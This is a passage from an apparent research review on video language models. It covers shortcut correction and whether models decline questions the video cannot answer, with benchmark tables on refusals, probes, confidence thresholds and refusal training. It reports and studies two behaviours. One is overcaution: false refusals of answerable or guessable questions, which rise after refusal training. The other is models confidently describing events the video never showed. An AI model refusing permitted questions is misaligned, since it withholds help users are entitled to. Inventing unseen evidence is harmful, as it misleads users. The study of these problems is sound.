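This moves the full state further from the other two. The method applies this correction in the late layers (28 to 35 in the experiment on where to intervene), and the model continues from the corrected state. The method skips a term when the two states are already similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

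The effect is easiest to see if one pretends that the correction acts directly on the answer scores. Suppose the full video gives "crying" a score of 2.0 and "crawling" 1.8, while the question alone gives them 2.0 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and only the question-only correction, the scores become

$$\text{crying: } 1.15 \times 2.0 - 0.15 \times 2.0 = 2.00, \qquad \text{crawling: } 1.15 \times 1.8 - 0 = 2.07$$

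The answer changes to "crawling". This is the idea behind Counterfactual VQA, whose first author, Yulei Niu, also co-wrote CLEAR. The method applies the same arithmetic whether or not the guess from the question was wrong, so it would spoil a correct answer if the baby really were crying. It also has the least effect where the shortcut is strongest, because a model that ignores the video has nearly the same state with and without it, which leaves almost no difference to amplify.

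To test the method, Liang and colleagues built S-MME, which has 320 questions about videos that average 15 minutes. The full video shows the correct answer to each question, but either the wording (148 questions) or a salient clip (172) suggests a particular wrong one. They recorded how often models chose that wrong answer. People chose it 3.2% of the time and answered 91.2% of the questions correctly. Each cell in the table gives the result without CLEAR, then with it.

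| Model | S-MME accuracy | S-MME, chose the suggested wrong answer | Video-MME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 9.5 / 12.7 | 59.1 / 53.9 | 59.0 / 61.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 18.2 / 21.7 | 46.2 / 40.5 | 63.1 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.5 / 26.5 | 44.0 / 36.9 | 65.1 / 70.9 |

All three models improve with CLEAR, but they still choose the suggested wrong answer more often than the right one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain of 6 points on S-MME amounts to 19 questions. That gain may be slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of the five correction strengths that Liang and colleagues tried on S-MME. Stronger corrections made choosing the suggested answer slightly less common but lowered accuracy.

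CLEAR's gains on public benchmarks are more impressive, ranging from 2.4 to 7.8 points across the three models and four benchmarks. CLEAR takes 1.78 times as long as a normal run with 64 frames. Doubling the number of frames takes 1.86 times as long but raises Qwen3-VL-8B only to 67.0% on Video-MME, compared with 70.9% with CLEAR.

It is less clear that the gains come from removing shortcuts. Each correction helps most with the kind of error it targets, which supports Liang and colleagues' explanation. The question-only correction raises accuracy by 3.9 points where the wording misleads the model and by 1.6 where a clip does, while the salient correction raises it by 2.3 and 4.1 points, respectively. But the sets are so small that this pattern depends on a handful of questions. Pushing the model's state away from that of an unrelated question would show whether the choice of direction matters.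 Random importance scores provided a similar test for visual grounding.

Visual contrastive decoding, a related method, compares the answer scores for the real frames with those for frames full of noise. It barely changed the accuracy of the models that Shin and colleagues had fine-tuned. On Something-Something, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 89.7% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning and stayed at 89.2% for the one fine-tuned with VETO. Text-only accuracy can't show whether such methods weaken a shortcut, because without a video they have nothing to compare. CLEAR's full and question-only versions would be identical, so the correction would be zero. Testing these methods requires questions on which the text and the video point to different answers, as in S-MME.

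## Do models say so when the video does not hold the answer?

The remedies so far aim to improve answers to questions that the video can answer. Sometimes the video doesn't contain the answer, because a wall blocks the view or the crucial moment falls between two sampled frames, and then a model should decline to answer. Most video language models decline far less often than they should unless the prompt asks them to, and the usual grading method rewards them for answering anyway.

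### Scoring refusals

Two measures describe a system that may decline. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers}}{\text{questions}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers}}$$

Neither shows whether the system declined the right questions. Judging that also requires the rate of correct refusals among unanswerable questions and the rate of false refusals among answerable ones.

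Suppose two models get the same 100 questions, each with four options, and the frames show the answer to only 60 of them. One model always answers, and gets 54 of the 60 right and, by luck, 10 of the other 40. The other model is equally good at extracting answers from the frames but declines to answer when it finds no evidence. It declines all 40, plus 4 of the 60, 2 of which it would have got right.

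| | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64 | 52 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 4 |
| Coverage | 100% | 56% |
| Risk | 36% | 7% |
| False refusals | 0% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 52% |

Accuracy counts a refusal as an error, so the guesser scores 12 points higher. If a right answer instead earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, the guesser scores $64 - 36c$ and the abstainer scores $52 - 4c$. The abstainer scores higher when $c$ exceeds 0.375, and at $c = 1$ it leads by 48 to 28.

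The same scoring gives a rule for each question. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so answering beats declining when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses four times as many, the threshold rises to 80%. Accuracy sets the penalty for a wrong answer, $c$, to zero, which makes any guess worthwhile.

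### When the sampled frames miss the answer

A model can take in only a limited number of frames, so the frames it sees from a long video often don't contain the answer. For *VirtueBench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,328 questions from six existing benchmarks and rewrote the multiple-choice ones as free-text questions. They dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from one frame or from general knowledge. They sampled each video at up to five levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames, and annotators wrote a separate correct answer for each level. With 64 frames, about 38% of the questions can't be answered, and the correct response is that the video doesn't provide enough information.

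One question in *VirtueBench* is about the number of grandsons in the Gucci family tree. With 64 frames the tree is too fragmentary to read, yet a version of GPT-5 gave the right number, probably from memory. An ordinary benchmark would give it credit, but *VirtueBench* marks the answer wrong because the prompt told the model to use only the frames and not to guess. With 1,024 frames the tree is legible and shows four grandsons, but Qwen3-VL-32B still declined to answer, which is a false refusal.

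The table gives results at 64 frames for 10 of the 25 models.

| Model | Answerable questions, right | Unanswerable questions, declined | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.1% | 80.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 71.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.3% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 33.5% | 50.3% |
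| GPT-5-chat | 61.7% | 19.8% | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 40.8% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 44.7% | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| Keye-VL-8B | 39.7% | 0.2% | 24.6% |

A model that answers questions well may still fail to decline those the video can't answer. GPT-5-chat did best on the answerable questions but declined only a fifth of the unanswerable ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on answerable questions was 16 points lower, but it declined far more of the unanswerable ones, and its combined score was 10 points higher than GPT-5-chat's.

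The combined score is easy to game. A program that declined every question would score 38.4% at this level, higher than 14 of the 25 models. Yu and colleagues don't report how often models declined answerable questions, so it is unclear how selective the top models are. Qwen2.5-VL-72B declined the most unanswerable questions but got only 30.1% of the answerable ones right. Even if it declined all of the other 69.9%, its refusal rate would still be 10 points higher on unanswerable questions, so its refusals depended at least a little on the evidence. By the same reasoning, the gap for GPT-4o is at least 17 points.

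These figures come from a prompt that forbids guessing. Yu and colleagues report that without that instruction, correct refusals fell by nearly half in most of the models that had been declining to answer, though they plot the comparison only for Qwen3-VL models. Correct refusals fell even further in the versions that write out their reasoning before answering.

More frames did not make models better at declining to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 58.0% of the unanswerable questions at 64 frames and 23.0% at 1,024. The two sets of questions differ, and those still unanswerable at 1,024 frames are probably unusually hard. A longer input is also more likely to contain something that looks relevant.

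### Pairs of videos that differ in one respect

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) measures false refusals directly by pairing every unanswerable case with an answerable twin. It contains 1,404 such pairs, made with a physics simulator. In some pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome of a collision or a fall in only one of the two videos. In others, one video stops before a tumbling die or a rolling ball comes to rest. Half of the pairs use the same complete video twice and change the question, for example to "What is the weight of the red color?"

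Their score combines accuracy $A$ on the answerable versions, the share $R$ of unanswerable versions that the model declines, and the share $F$ of answerable versions that it declines:

$$\text{score} = A \times \max(0,\; R - F)$$

A model that always declines scores zero, and so does one that never declines. On the videos with a hidden outcome, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.9% of the answerable versions correctly, declined 44.1% of the unanswerable ones and declined 2.6% of the answerable ones:

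$$0.739 \times (0.441 - 0.026) = 0.31$$

The standard prompt described the model as part of a robot whose real-time decisions would be guided by the model's output. It included a request for a final answer but contained nothing about declining. A second prompt added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. The table shows percentages without and then with this instruction, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. The scores are also averaged over the four parts, so they differ slightly from what the formula gives for the averaged percentages.

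| Model | Right, answerable | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 / 65 | 49 / 78 | 1.5 / 4.3 | 0.292 / 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 / 72 | 30 / 83 | 1.5 / 4.2 | 0.199 / 0.564 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 70 / 71 | 10 / 57 | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.064 / 0.400 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 70 / 71 | 38 / 66 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 0.246 / 0.441 |
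| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 / 52 | 28 / 39 | 1.1 / 8.9 | 0.142 / 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47 / 46 | 43 / 76 | 2.8 / 25.6 | 0.160 / 0.215 |

The instruction has almost no downside for the large models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 53 percentage points more of the unanswerable versions and about 3 points more of the answerable ones, and it was right just as often.

Gemma, a small open model, went from declining 2.8% of the answerable versions to declining 25.6%, and the formula penalizes it heavily for this. But its accuracy fell by only about a point, so most of the new refusals must have replaced wrong answers, which dropped from about 50% of the answerable versions to 29%. The videos did contain the answers to those questions, but Gemma could not find them, and declining was better than guessing if wrong answers do more harm than refusals.

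### Missing evidence and impossible questions

Models declined questions with impossible wording about four times as often as questions whose visual evidence was missing. That figure is the median across models and comes from a first version of the benchmark, before the researchers corrected or discarded some faulty pairs. The ratio varied widely between parts of the benchmark. Where a wall hid the outcome, most models declined both kinds of question at fairly similar rates. Where the video stopped early, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct declined 12.9% of the questions about the missing outcome and 82.3% of the questions with impossible wording.

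Differences between the two sets of impossible questions explain much of this. The questions paired with the unfinished videos contain a false premise or a category error, such as asking how much a color weighs, so a model can reject them from the text alone. The questions paired with the hidden outcomes ask for details that even the complete video doesn't show, so the model has to look. A benchmark full of nonsensical questions would have the same weakness as the robot questions of Wu and colleagues, which a model could sort without the video.

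Models also decline to answer more often when something visibly blocks the view. In the first version of the benchmark, they declined 27.0% of the time in three kinds of scene with an obvious obstacle, such as two balls racing through a tunnel, and 4.9% of the time in the other twelve. Every frame of an unfinished video looks normal, so the model has to infer that the outcome comes after the video ends.

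The type of question also strongly affects how often models decline. In scenes that required counting falling balls, models declined 1.3% of the time, and only 6.6% even with the instruction. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found the same tendency when it asked four open models 1,300 questions about still images without supplying the images. Three never declined, and the fourth, Gemma-4-31B, declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

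Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 cases from each of six models in which the model failed to decline, and found that 87 to 99% of the replies described something the video didn't show. For one video in which an object's motion is completely hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the object entered from the right, hit the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back.

### Sensing and saying

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to detect that the evidence was missing, or it may have detected this internally without changing its answer. These failures need different fixes, and a refusal rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

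The effect of the instruction is evidence for the second explanation. With the instruction, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rates for the two versions of a pair grew from 28.5 to about 79 points. If the instruction had made the model decline at random, refusals would have risen equally for both versions. The model could already tell the two versions apart in most pairs, but it answered anyway under the standard prompt.

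Pramono and colleagues looked for a difference between answerable and unanswerable cases in the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of cases apart using these vectors. They report its performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unanswerable case than to a randomly chosen answerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

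Testing the probe on the same kind of video it was trained on would show little, because it could just detect the wall. In that setup it reached a perfect AUROC of 1 from the first layer on. The researchers therefore trained it on one part of the benchmark and tested it on another, for example on hidden outcomes and then on impossible questions. The twelve combinations gave AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91, with a median of 0.83. These values are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best of 37 layers for each combination. The results changed little when they used only the unanswerable cases that the model had gone on to answer, so its hidden states differed between answerable and unanswerable cases even when its replies did not show it.

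A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe found, the researchers took the average difference between its hidden states for unanswerable and answerable cases and added it to the hidden states as the model wrote a reply. With the "I don't know" instruction in the prompt, this raised refusals of answerable questions from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference lowered refusals of unanswerable questions from 67% to 32%, so the difference influences whether the model declines. Under the standard prompt, however, adding it raised refusals only from 0% to 1%, perhaps because that prompt discourages the model from declining.

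That last result doesn't generalize. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, adding the direction produced refusals under either prompt, and Gemma's results fell in between. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge, although its transfer between such different kinds of missing evidence makes that less likely.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) find a similar gap using unedited photographs rather than simulated balls and dice. They removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable, until a classifier given only the text did no better than chance. When models were asked only to answer the questions, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and three closed models declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the question was answerable, the open models correctly said no 78.0% of the time and the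 closed models 94.9%.

Those two numbers overstate how well the models detect unanswerable questions, because the models also rejected answerable ones when asked directly. The open models wrongly rejected 22.8% and the closed ones 31.6%. Subtracting these rates leaves margins of 55 points for the open models and 63 for the closed ones, compared with 11 and 14 when the models simply answered. Hidden states also separate answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. So the models can detect unanswerable questions much better than their ordinary answers show, but a developer who put the direct question before every answer would lose nearly a third of the answerable questions with the closed models.

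Newer models do better on real video. Zhang and colleagues' full ClueProbe set includes 631 questions about clips that show the scene but nothing that bears on the answer. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of them under a plain prompt and 78.0% when the prompt offered refusal as an option. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 39.4% and 86.2%. With the option available, both models declined at most 0.5% of the questions that the video does answer.

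Open models had the most trouble with questions about events before or after the clip, which fits the results for unfinished physics videos. When the prompt let them decline to answer, seven of the eight declined these questions less often than questions about a target that was out of view or too small to make out.

For many real questions, the video suggests an answer without proving it. One ClueProbe video shows a worker scraping a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next. The finished flooring is only a clue, so the best reply is a guess that the model labels as a guess. Under the plain prompt, the ten models reached the answer that the clue supports on 76.8% of such questions but presented it as a guess on only 1.1%. When the prompt allowed guessing and refusing, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a suitable guess about half the time. Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 1.6%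 of these questions and refused 51.3%, so permission to decline mostly led it to refuse where it had been overconfident.

Reasoning step by step could help a model decline questions it can't answer, but the evidence is mixed. In the physics videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate on unanswerable questions was 4 to 13 percentage points higher with reasoning than without. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B declined 71.7% of impossible questions, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary version. In about a quarter of the reasoning version's sampled failures, its reasoning included doubts about the evidence, but it still gave a definite answer. In *VirtueBench*, reasoning was associated with more refusals in GPT-5 and fewer in Qwen3-VL-32B.

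### Confidence thresholds

If a model has uncertainty that its answers don't express, a developer could have it report its confidence and let a program decline to answer when that confidence is too low. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 NExT-QA questions. The model received up to 18 frames and returned an option and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program kept the answer if the confidence reached a threshold. This is the rule from the scoring example, with reported confidence in place of the true probability of being right. Ortiz traces the rule to work by Chow in 1970.

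| Threshold | Coverage, up to 18 frames | Risk, up to 18 frames | Coverage, 6 frames | Risk, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% | 97.3% | 27.4% |
| 0.63 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

With the full set of frames, a threshold of 0.71 cuts risk by more than half. The program discarded 105 answers, 52 wrong and 53 right. Under the earlier scoring rule, the threshold improves the score only if a wrong answer loses at least slightly more points than a right answer gains. That weighting is surely right for a medical or security system, but it may not be for casual questions about a home video.

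Ortiz then reduced the evidence to 6 frames. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and the average fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. He concludes that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient.

The table supports a milder conclusion. With 6 frames, the threshold of 0.71 accepted fewer answers and kept the risk at about 9%, as a user would want. Neighboring frames often show nearly the same thing, so removing two thirds of the frames removes less than two thirds of the useful information. Overall accuracy dropped by only about 4 points, and the drop of about 3 points in average confidence nearly matches that. In the example given of overconfidence, the model wrongly answered a question about two dogs with a confidence of 0.70, which the threshold of 0.71 would have rejected.

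Better evidence for his view comes from showing the model only half of each video. Ortiz asked for a single letter and recorded the probability the model gave to its choice. With 6 frames from the first half, accuracy fell from 82.4 to 77.3%, but the average probability barely changed, from 0.871 to 0.861. Questions about what is visible, as opposed to why or in what order things happened, show a hint of the same problem. With 6 evenly spaced frames and the threshold at 0.71, coverage on these questions stayed at 81% while accuracy dropped from 92.6 to 86.4%, a difference of five questions.

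These results come from one dataset and one model that is now several generations old, and newer models may report their confidence differently. The study also doesn't record which questions became unanswerable when frames were removed. *VirtueBench* labels this for every number of frames, so one could use it to check whether confidence falls only on those questions.

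## Does training models to decline make them more reliable?

A confidence threshold leaves the model unchanged. Several research groups have instead trained models to decline, and these models give fewer wrong answers. Most of them also decline some questions they would have answered correctly, and they are best at declining the kinds of questions they were trained on.

### Detection after admitting-ignorance training

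To see whether their models had learned to decline, Li and colleagues altered the test questions in the same way as the training questions. A multiple-choice model counted as declining if it picked "not given", and an open-ended one if its ignorance output exceeded a threshold. The table shows the percentage of altered questions that each model declined.

| Altered questions | All-in-one-S | All-in-one-B | InternVideo-B | InternVideo-L |
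|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGIF-Action, displaced | 83.5 | 89.7 | 40.5 | 50.0 |
| TGIF-Action, perturbed | 15.9 | 23.6 | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| TGIF-FrameQA, displaced | 71.5 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| MSVD-QA, displaced | 87.6 | 89.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 |

The models detected 40.5 to 95.5% of displaced questions and 15.9 to 49.6% of perturbed ones. The perturbed questions come only from TGIF-Action.

As Li and colleagues expected, All-in-one did much worse on perturbed questions than on displaced ones, but InternVideo did about equally badly on both. The templates may partly explain InternVideo's result, because a displaced question can differ from the original by only two words, as when "What does the man do 3 times?" replaces "What does the boy do 2 times?" This doesn't explain why All-in-one did so much better on displaced questions, though the random answer options may have helped by revealing the mismatch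 without the video.

False refusals were rare in the multiple-choice format. When models could still decline unaltered questions, they declined 0.6% of them on TGIF-Action and 0.4% on TGIF-Transition. Li and colleagues report neither this rate nor the threshold for the open-ended datasets. A lower threshold would have raised the 95.5% on MSVD-QA, so that figure doesn't show how selective the model is.

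Suppose InternVideo-L receives 1,000 questions in the style of TGIF-Action, of which 100 are perturbed. Without a way to decline, it gets all 100 wrong, plus about 26 of the others, so its risk is 12.6%. If it can decline, it declines about 50 of the perturbed questions and, by mistake, about 5 of the others. That leaves roughly 76 wrong answers out of 945, a risk of 8%. So the training could make a model more reliable on mismatches of this kind, as long as developers keep the option to decline after training.

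Li and colleagues write, however, that they sought higher test accuracy "rather than improving the reliability of models". They don't report coverage or risk, or how often a model with ordinary training would choose "not given". They also warn that their method may depend heavily on the kinds of alterations used in training and adapt poorly to situations the training didn't cover.

### Training on altered descriptions

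Yoon and colleagues set out to make video language models decline unanswerable questions, a goal they call alignment for answerability. They argue that models answer such questions mainly because nobody has trained them not to. In their example of the video without a cat, the model correctly answers that there is no cat when asked directly, but names a breed when asked what breed the cat is.

The training data start from videos that already have written descriptions. One source, MOMA-LRG, stores each description as a source object, a relation and a target object, such as a police officer looking at pedestrians. A program replaces one of the three with another from the same category. A second source, DiDeMo, has ordinary captions, in which the program swaps an adjective for another of the same type, such as one color for another. GPT-4 Turbo then uses the altered description to write a question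 and a target answer explaining why the question can't be answered from the video.

Applied to the crawling baby, the three kinds of changes might produce these questions:

| What changes | Altered description | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A dog crawls on the red rug | What breed is the dog on the rug? |
| Relation | The baby sits under the red rug | Why is the baby under the rug? |
| Attribute | The baby crawls on the blue rug | Who put the blue rug there? |

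The result resembles perturbation, but the model also learns to give a reason. Yoon and colleagues made 10,000 training questions of each kind and added 30,000 answerable ones from another dataset. Their test set combined 300 unanswerable questions checked by people with 300 answerable ones from ActivityNet-QA, a set of questions about web videos. The training questions went through only an automatic filter, so some may still be answerable.

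Two of their scores compare each model before and after training:

$$\text{excessive refusal} = \frac{\text{answerable questions right before, declined after}}{\text{answerable questions right before}}$$

$$\text{discretion} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions not declined before, declined after}}{\text{unanswerable questions not declined before}}$$

They trained three models in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Each cell shows the supervised fine-tuning result first, then the preference optimization result.

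| Model | Excessive refusal | Discretion | Overall accuracy (before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.49 (0.24) |
| VideoChat2 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.54 (0.22) |
| VLM-RLAIF | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.53 (0.25) |

Overall accuracy roughly doubled, but half of the test questions are unanswerable, and the original models got essentially none of those right. Any training that taught them to decline would have raised the score considerably.

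Before training, Video-LLaVA correctly answered about 144 of the 300 answerable questions. After supervised fine-tuning, it declined about 72 of those 144, compared with about 20 after preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning also produced about 21 more correct refusals than preference optimization. It therefore lost about 52 more right answers to avoid about 21 more unsupported ones, which is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does at least two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

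For VideoChat2, the same calculation favors supervised fine-tuning, which lost 21 additional right answers but avoided 42 unsupported ones. Preference optimization loses fewer right answers in all three models, but whether it is better depends on the model and on how harmful an error is. The counts also omit cases where a refusal replaced a wrong answer to an answerable question, which would favor whichever method produced more of them.

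Attribute mismatches were the hardest for the models. After supervised fine-tuning, Video-LLaVA declined with the right reason on 46% of the object questions, 51% of the relation questions and 30% of the attribute questions. For VLM-RLAIF, the figures were 63%, 69% and 35%. The training data had equal numbers of each kind, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. A question that gets a rug's color wrong still matches more of the video than a question about a dog that isn't there, much as a perturbed question fits its video better than most displaced ones do.

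The answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, both in training and in the test. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the unanswerable questions from altered descriptions, so they may have a recognizable style. A model could learn to decline questions in that style without checking the video, and it would still score well on the test. Yoon and colleagues don't report results for a model trained without the video, which would show how well a model can identify unanswerable questions from their style alone.

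### Prompts and simpler questions

Instead of training, Yoon and colleagues also tried instructing the model to call a question unanswerable, and explain why, if it could not be answered from the video. The three models they tested this way newly declined only 3 to 7% of the unanswerable questions, and a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Video did hardly better than the 7-billion-parameter version. They conclude that prompting is not enough.

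The conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of unanswerable question. When Zhang and colleagues, who built ClueProbe, gave the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video a prompt that let it answer, guess or decline, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 5.1% to 73.6%. Their prompt supplies the exact sentence to use for declining, which may help, but the more important difference is in the questions. Yoon and colleagues' questions have a false premise, such as that a cat is present, while ClueProbe's main questions are about something the video doesn't reveal, such as the color of the camera wearer's hair. On ClueProbe's false-premise questions, three open models declined at most 26.0% of the time even with permission. Permission to decline therefore seems to help a model much less when the question has a false premise.

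Since models can often tell that an object is absent when asked directly, Yoon and colleagues also split each question into simpler ones. Before answering the question about the breed, the model has to say whether there is a cat. This method did better than the original models without any training, but worse than the trained models. Evaluation also took six times as much computation, partly because a larger language model had to check the additional answers. The method also depends on the model perceiving the detail correctly, which is less likely for a color or a brief action than for a cat.

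### Partial evidence

Both methods so far treat a question as either answerable or not. ClueProbe has a level in between. Its 1,721 questions about 598 short clips fall into three groups according to what the video shows:

- For the 661 answerable questions, the video settles the answer. A mechanic tightens wheel nuts with an impact wrench in full view, and the question asks for the type of tool.
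- For the 429 guessable questions, the answer isn't visible, but a visible object, state or action narrows it to a few candidates. Only the neck of an instrument is in the frame, with strings under someone's fingers, so it could be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.
- For the 631 unanswerable questions, nothing visible favors one answer over another.

Depending on the question, the right response is a definite answer, a guess that signals uncertainty, or a refusal. A question is guessable only if a second viewer can verify the clue, which rules out guesses based only on what is typical. If a baby's face and body were out of view, for example, guessing "crying" would rely on a stereotype. Two annotators who independently labeled 60 questions agreed on 57.

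Zhang and colleagues used these levels for a controlled experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B. They wrote 546 training questions about household videos: 205 answerable, 147 guessable and 194 unanswerable. They trained one copy of the model to decline both the guessable and the unanswerable questions, which is the usual method. They trained a second copy with the same data and settings, except that the target answers for the guessable questions had the form "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. Training changed only the language model, not the vision encoder. Both copies were trained with the prompt that permits all three responses.

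A third copy was trained with the guess targets under two prompts, the permissive one and a plain one that asks for a brief answer. Each table cell gives the percentage under the permissive prompt, then under the plain one.

| Training | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Guessable, suitable guess | Guessable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 / 89.1 | 2.7 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 0.2 | 50.3 / 0.2 | 86.7 / 10.6 |
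| Refusal targets | 79.9 / 92.1 | 15.7 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 91.6 / 31.7 | 99.2 / 74.2 |
| Guess targets | 84.4 / 93.2 | 2.1 / 0.0 | 40.4 / 11.7 | 30.8 / 4.2 | 87.3 / 47.4 |
| Guess targets, both prompts | 88.0 / 85.9 | 1.1 / 2.0 | 50.2 / 37.9 | 17.5 / 33.1 | 80.2 / 88.7 |

Under the permissive prompt, training on refusal targets raised correct refusals to 99.2%, but the model also declined 91.6% of the guessable questions. False refusals on answerable questions rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. Training on guess targets raised suitable guesses to 40.4%, from 1.6% in the main evaluation and 1.4% in the rerun that the table uses. False refusals did not increase, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 6 points, mostly because the model hedged on some of them.

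The two copies differ only in those 147 targets, so the targets must have caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that treating partial evidence as no evidence teaches a model to decline whenever anything is missing. A simpler possible explanation is that refusal targets raise the share of training examples that end in a refusal to 62%, compared with 36% with guess targets, and a larger share tends to make models decline more in general. Training another copy on the same 205 answerable questions and 341 truly unanswerable ones would show whether the share alone produces the false refusals.

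Refusal training looks much better under the plain prompt, which, like an ordinary user's question, doesn't mention refusal. The model declined 74.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 10.6%, and only 0.3% of answerable ones, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. It still declined 31.7% of the guessable questions. The first copy with guess targets declined only 47.4% of unanswerable questions under this prompt, but training with both prompts raised that to 88.7%.

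### Is the trained model more reliable?

The rates in the table don't directly give coverage and risk, but Zhang and colleagues also counted each type of response under the permissive prompt. In the next table, coverage is the share of all questions that got an answer or a guess.

| Training | Coverage | Definite answers that were right | Guesses that were right | Refusals that were of unanswerable questions |
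|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 82.3% | – | 69.7% |
| Refusal targets | 35% | 93.8% | – | 55.7% |
| Guess targets | 59% | 89.5% | 69.8% | 79.1% |
| Guess targets, both prompts | 66% | 89.0% | 59.6% | 86.1% |

Refusal training cut the risk that a definite answer was wrong from 17.7% to 6.2%. By that measure, it made the model much more reliable, although coverage fell by more than a third. The 55.7% in the last column is low because it counts refusing a guessable question as a mistake. If those refusals count as correct, about 91% of all refusals were right.

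The scoring rule from the previous section, with its penalty $c$ for a wrong response, gives a way to weigh the two trained models. With refusal targets, the model gave about 561 right and 37 wrong responses. With guess targets, it gave about 854 right and 169 wrong, counting a wrong guess as harshly as a wrong answer. The refusal-trained model comes out ahead when

$$561 - 37c > 854 - 169c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c > 2.2$$

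A security firm reviewing footage might well set the penalty higher than that, which would make refusal training the better choice. With a lower penalty, guess training is better, even though it gets no credit under this rule for warning the user. Guess training beats the original model at any penalty because it produced more right responses and slightly fewer wrong ones.

The training also changed how the model responded to videos unlike those it was trained on. The training videos were all third-person recordings of household activities, while half of ClueProbe's clips come from head-mounted cameras. On those clips, suitable guesses rose from 1.6% to 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues also took 300 questions from STAR that ask what a person will do next, and removed the answer options. The original model declined 79.3% of them. After training with guess targets, the model guessed on 73.7%, but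 only about a third of those guesses named the action that followed. Predicting an action is hard, and several predictions may be reasonable, but users who have learned that "probably" means a 70% chance would trust these guesses too much.

Guess training had other side effects. Under the permissive prompt, the original model declined 99.5% of questions about a black screen. This fell to 95.0% after training with guess targets and to 63.5% after training with both prompts, which also produced the most suitable guesses. When a question about an unanswerable detail suggested a wrong answer, the trained models adopted the suggestion 39% and 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the original. But they usually hedged, and stated the suggestion as fact in only 5% and 7% of cases, compared with 23% for the original.

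The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B benefited less. Guess targets raised its suitable guesses from 12.4% to 22.5%, but false refusals on answerable questions also rose, from 0.6% to 7.1%, and refusal targets raised them to 10.7%. The claim that guess training adds no false refusals holds for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for this one. Before training, the smaller model declined only 40.9% of unanswerable questions, so it had to learn to decline and to guess at the same time.

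### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning allows developers to set the value of a refusal directly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two text models on medical exam questions with four options. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earned a fixed reward $r$. If the model is right with probability $p$, an answer earns $2p - 1$ on average, so answering pays when

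$$p > \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

The table compares this threshold with how often the trained models declined.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B declined | Qwen-3-4B declined |
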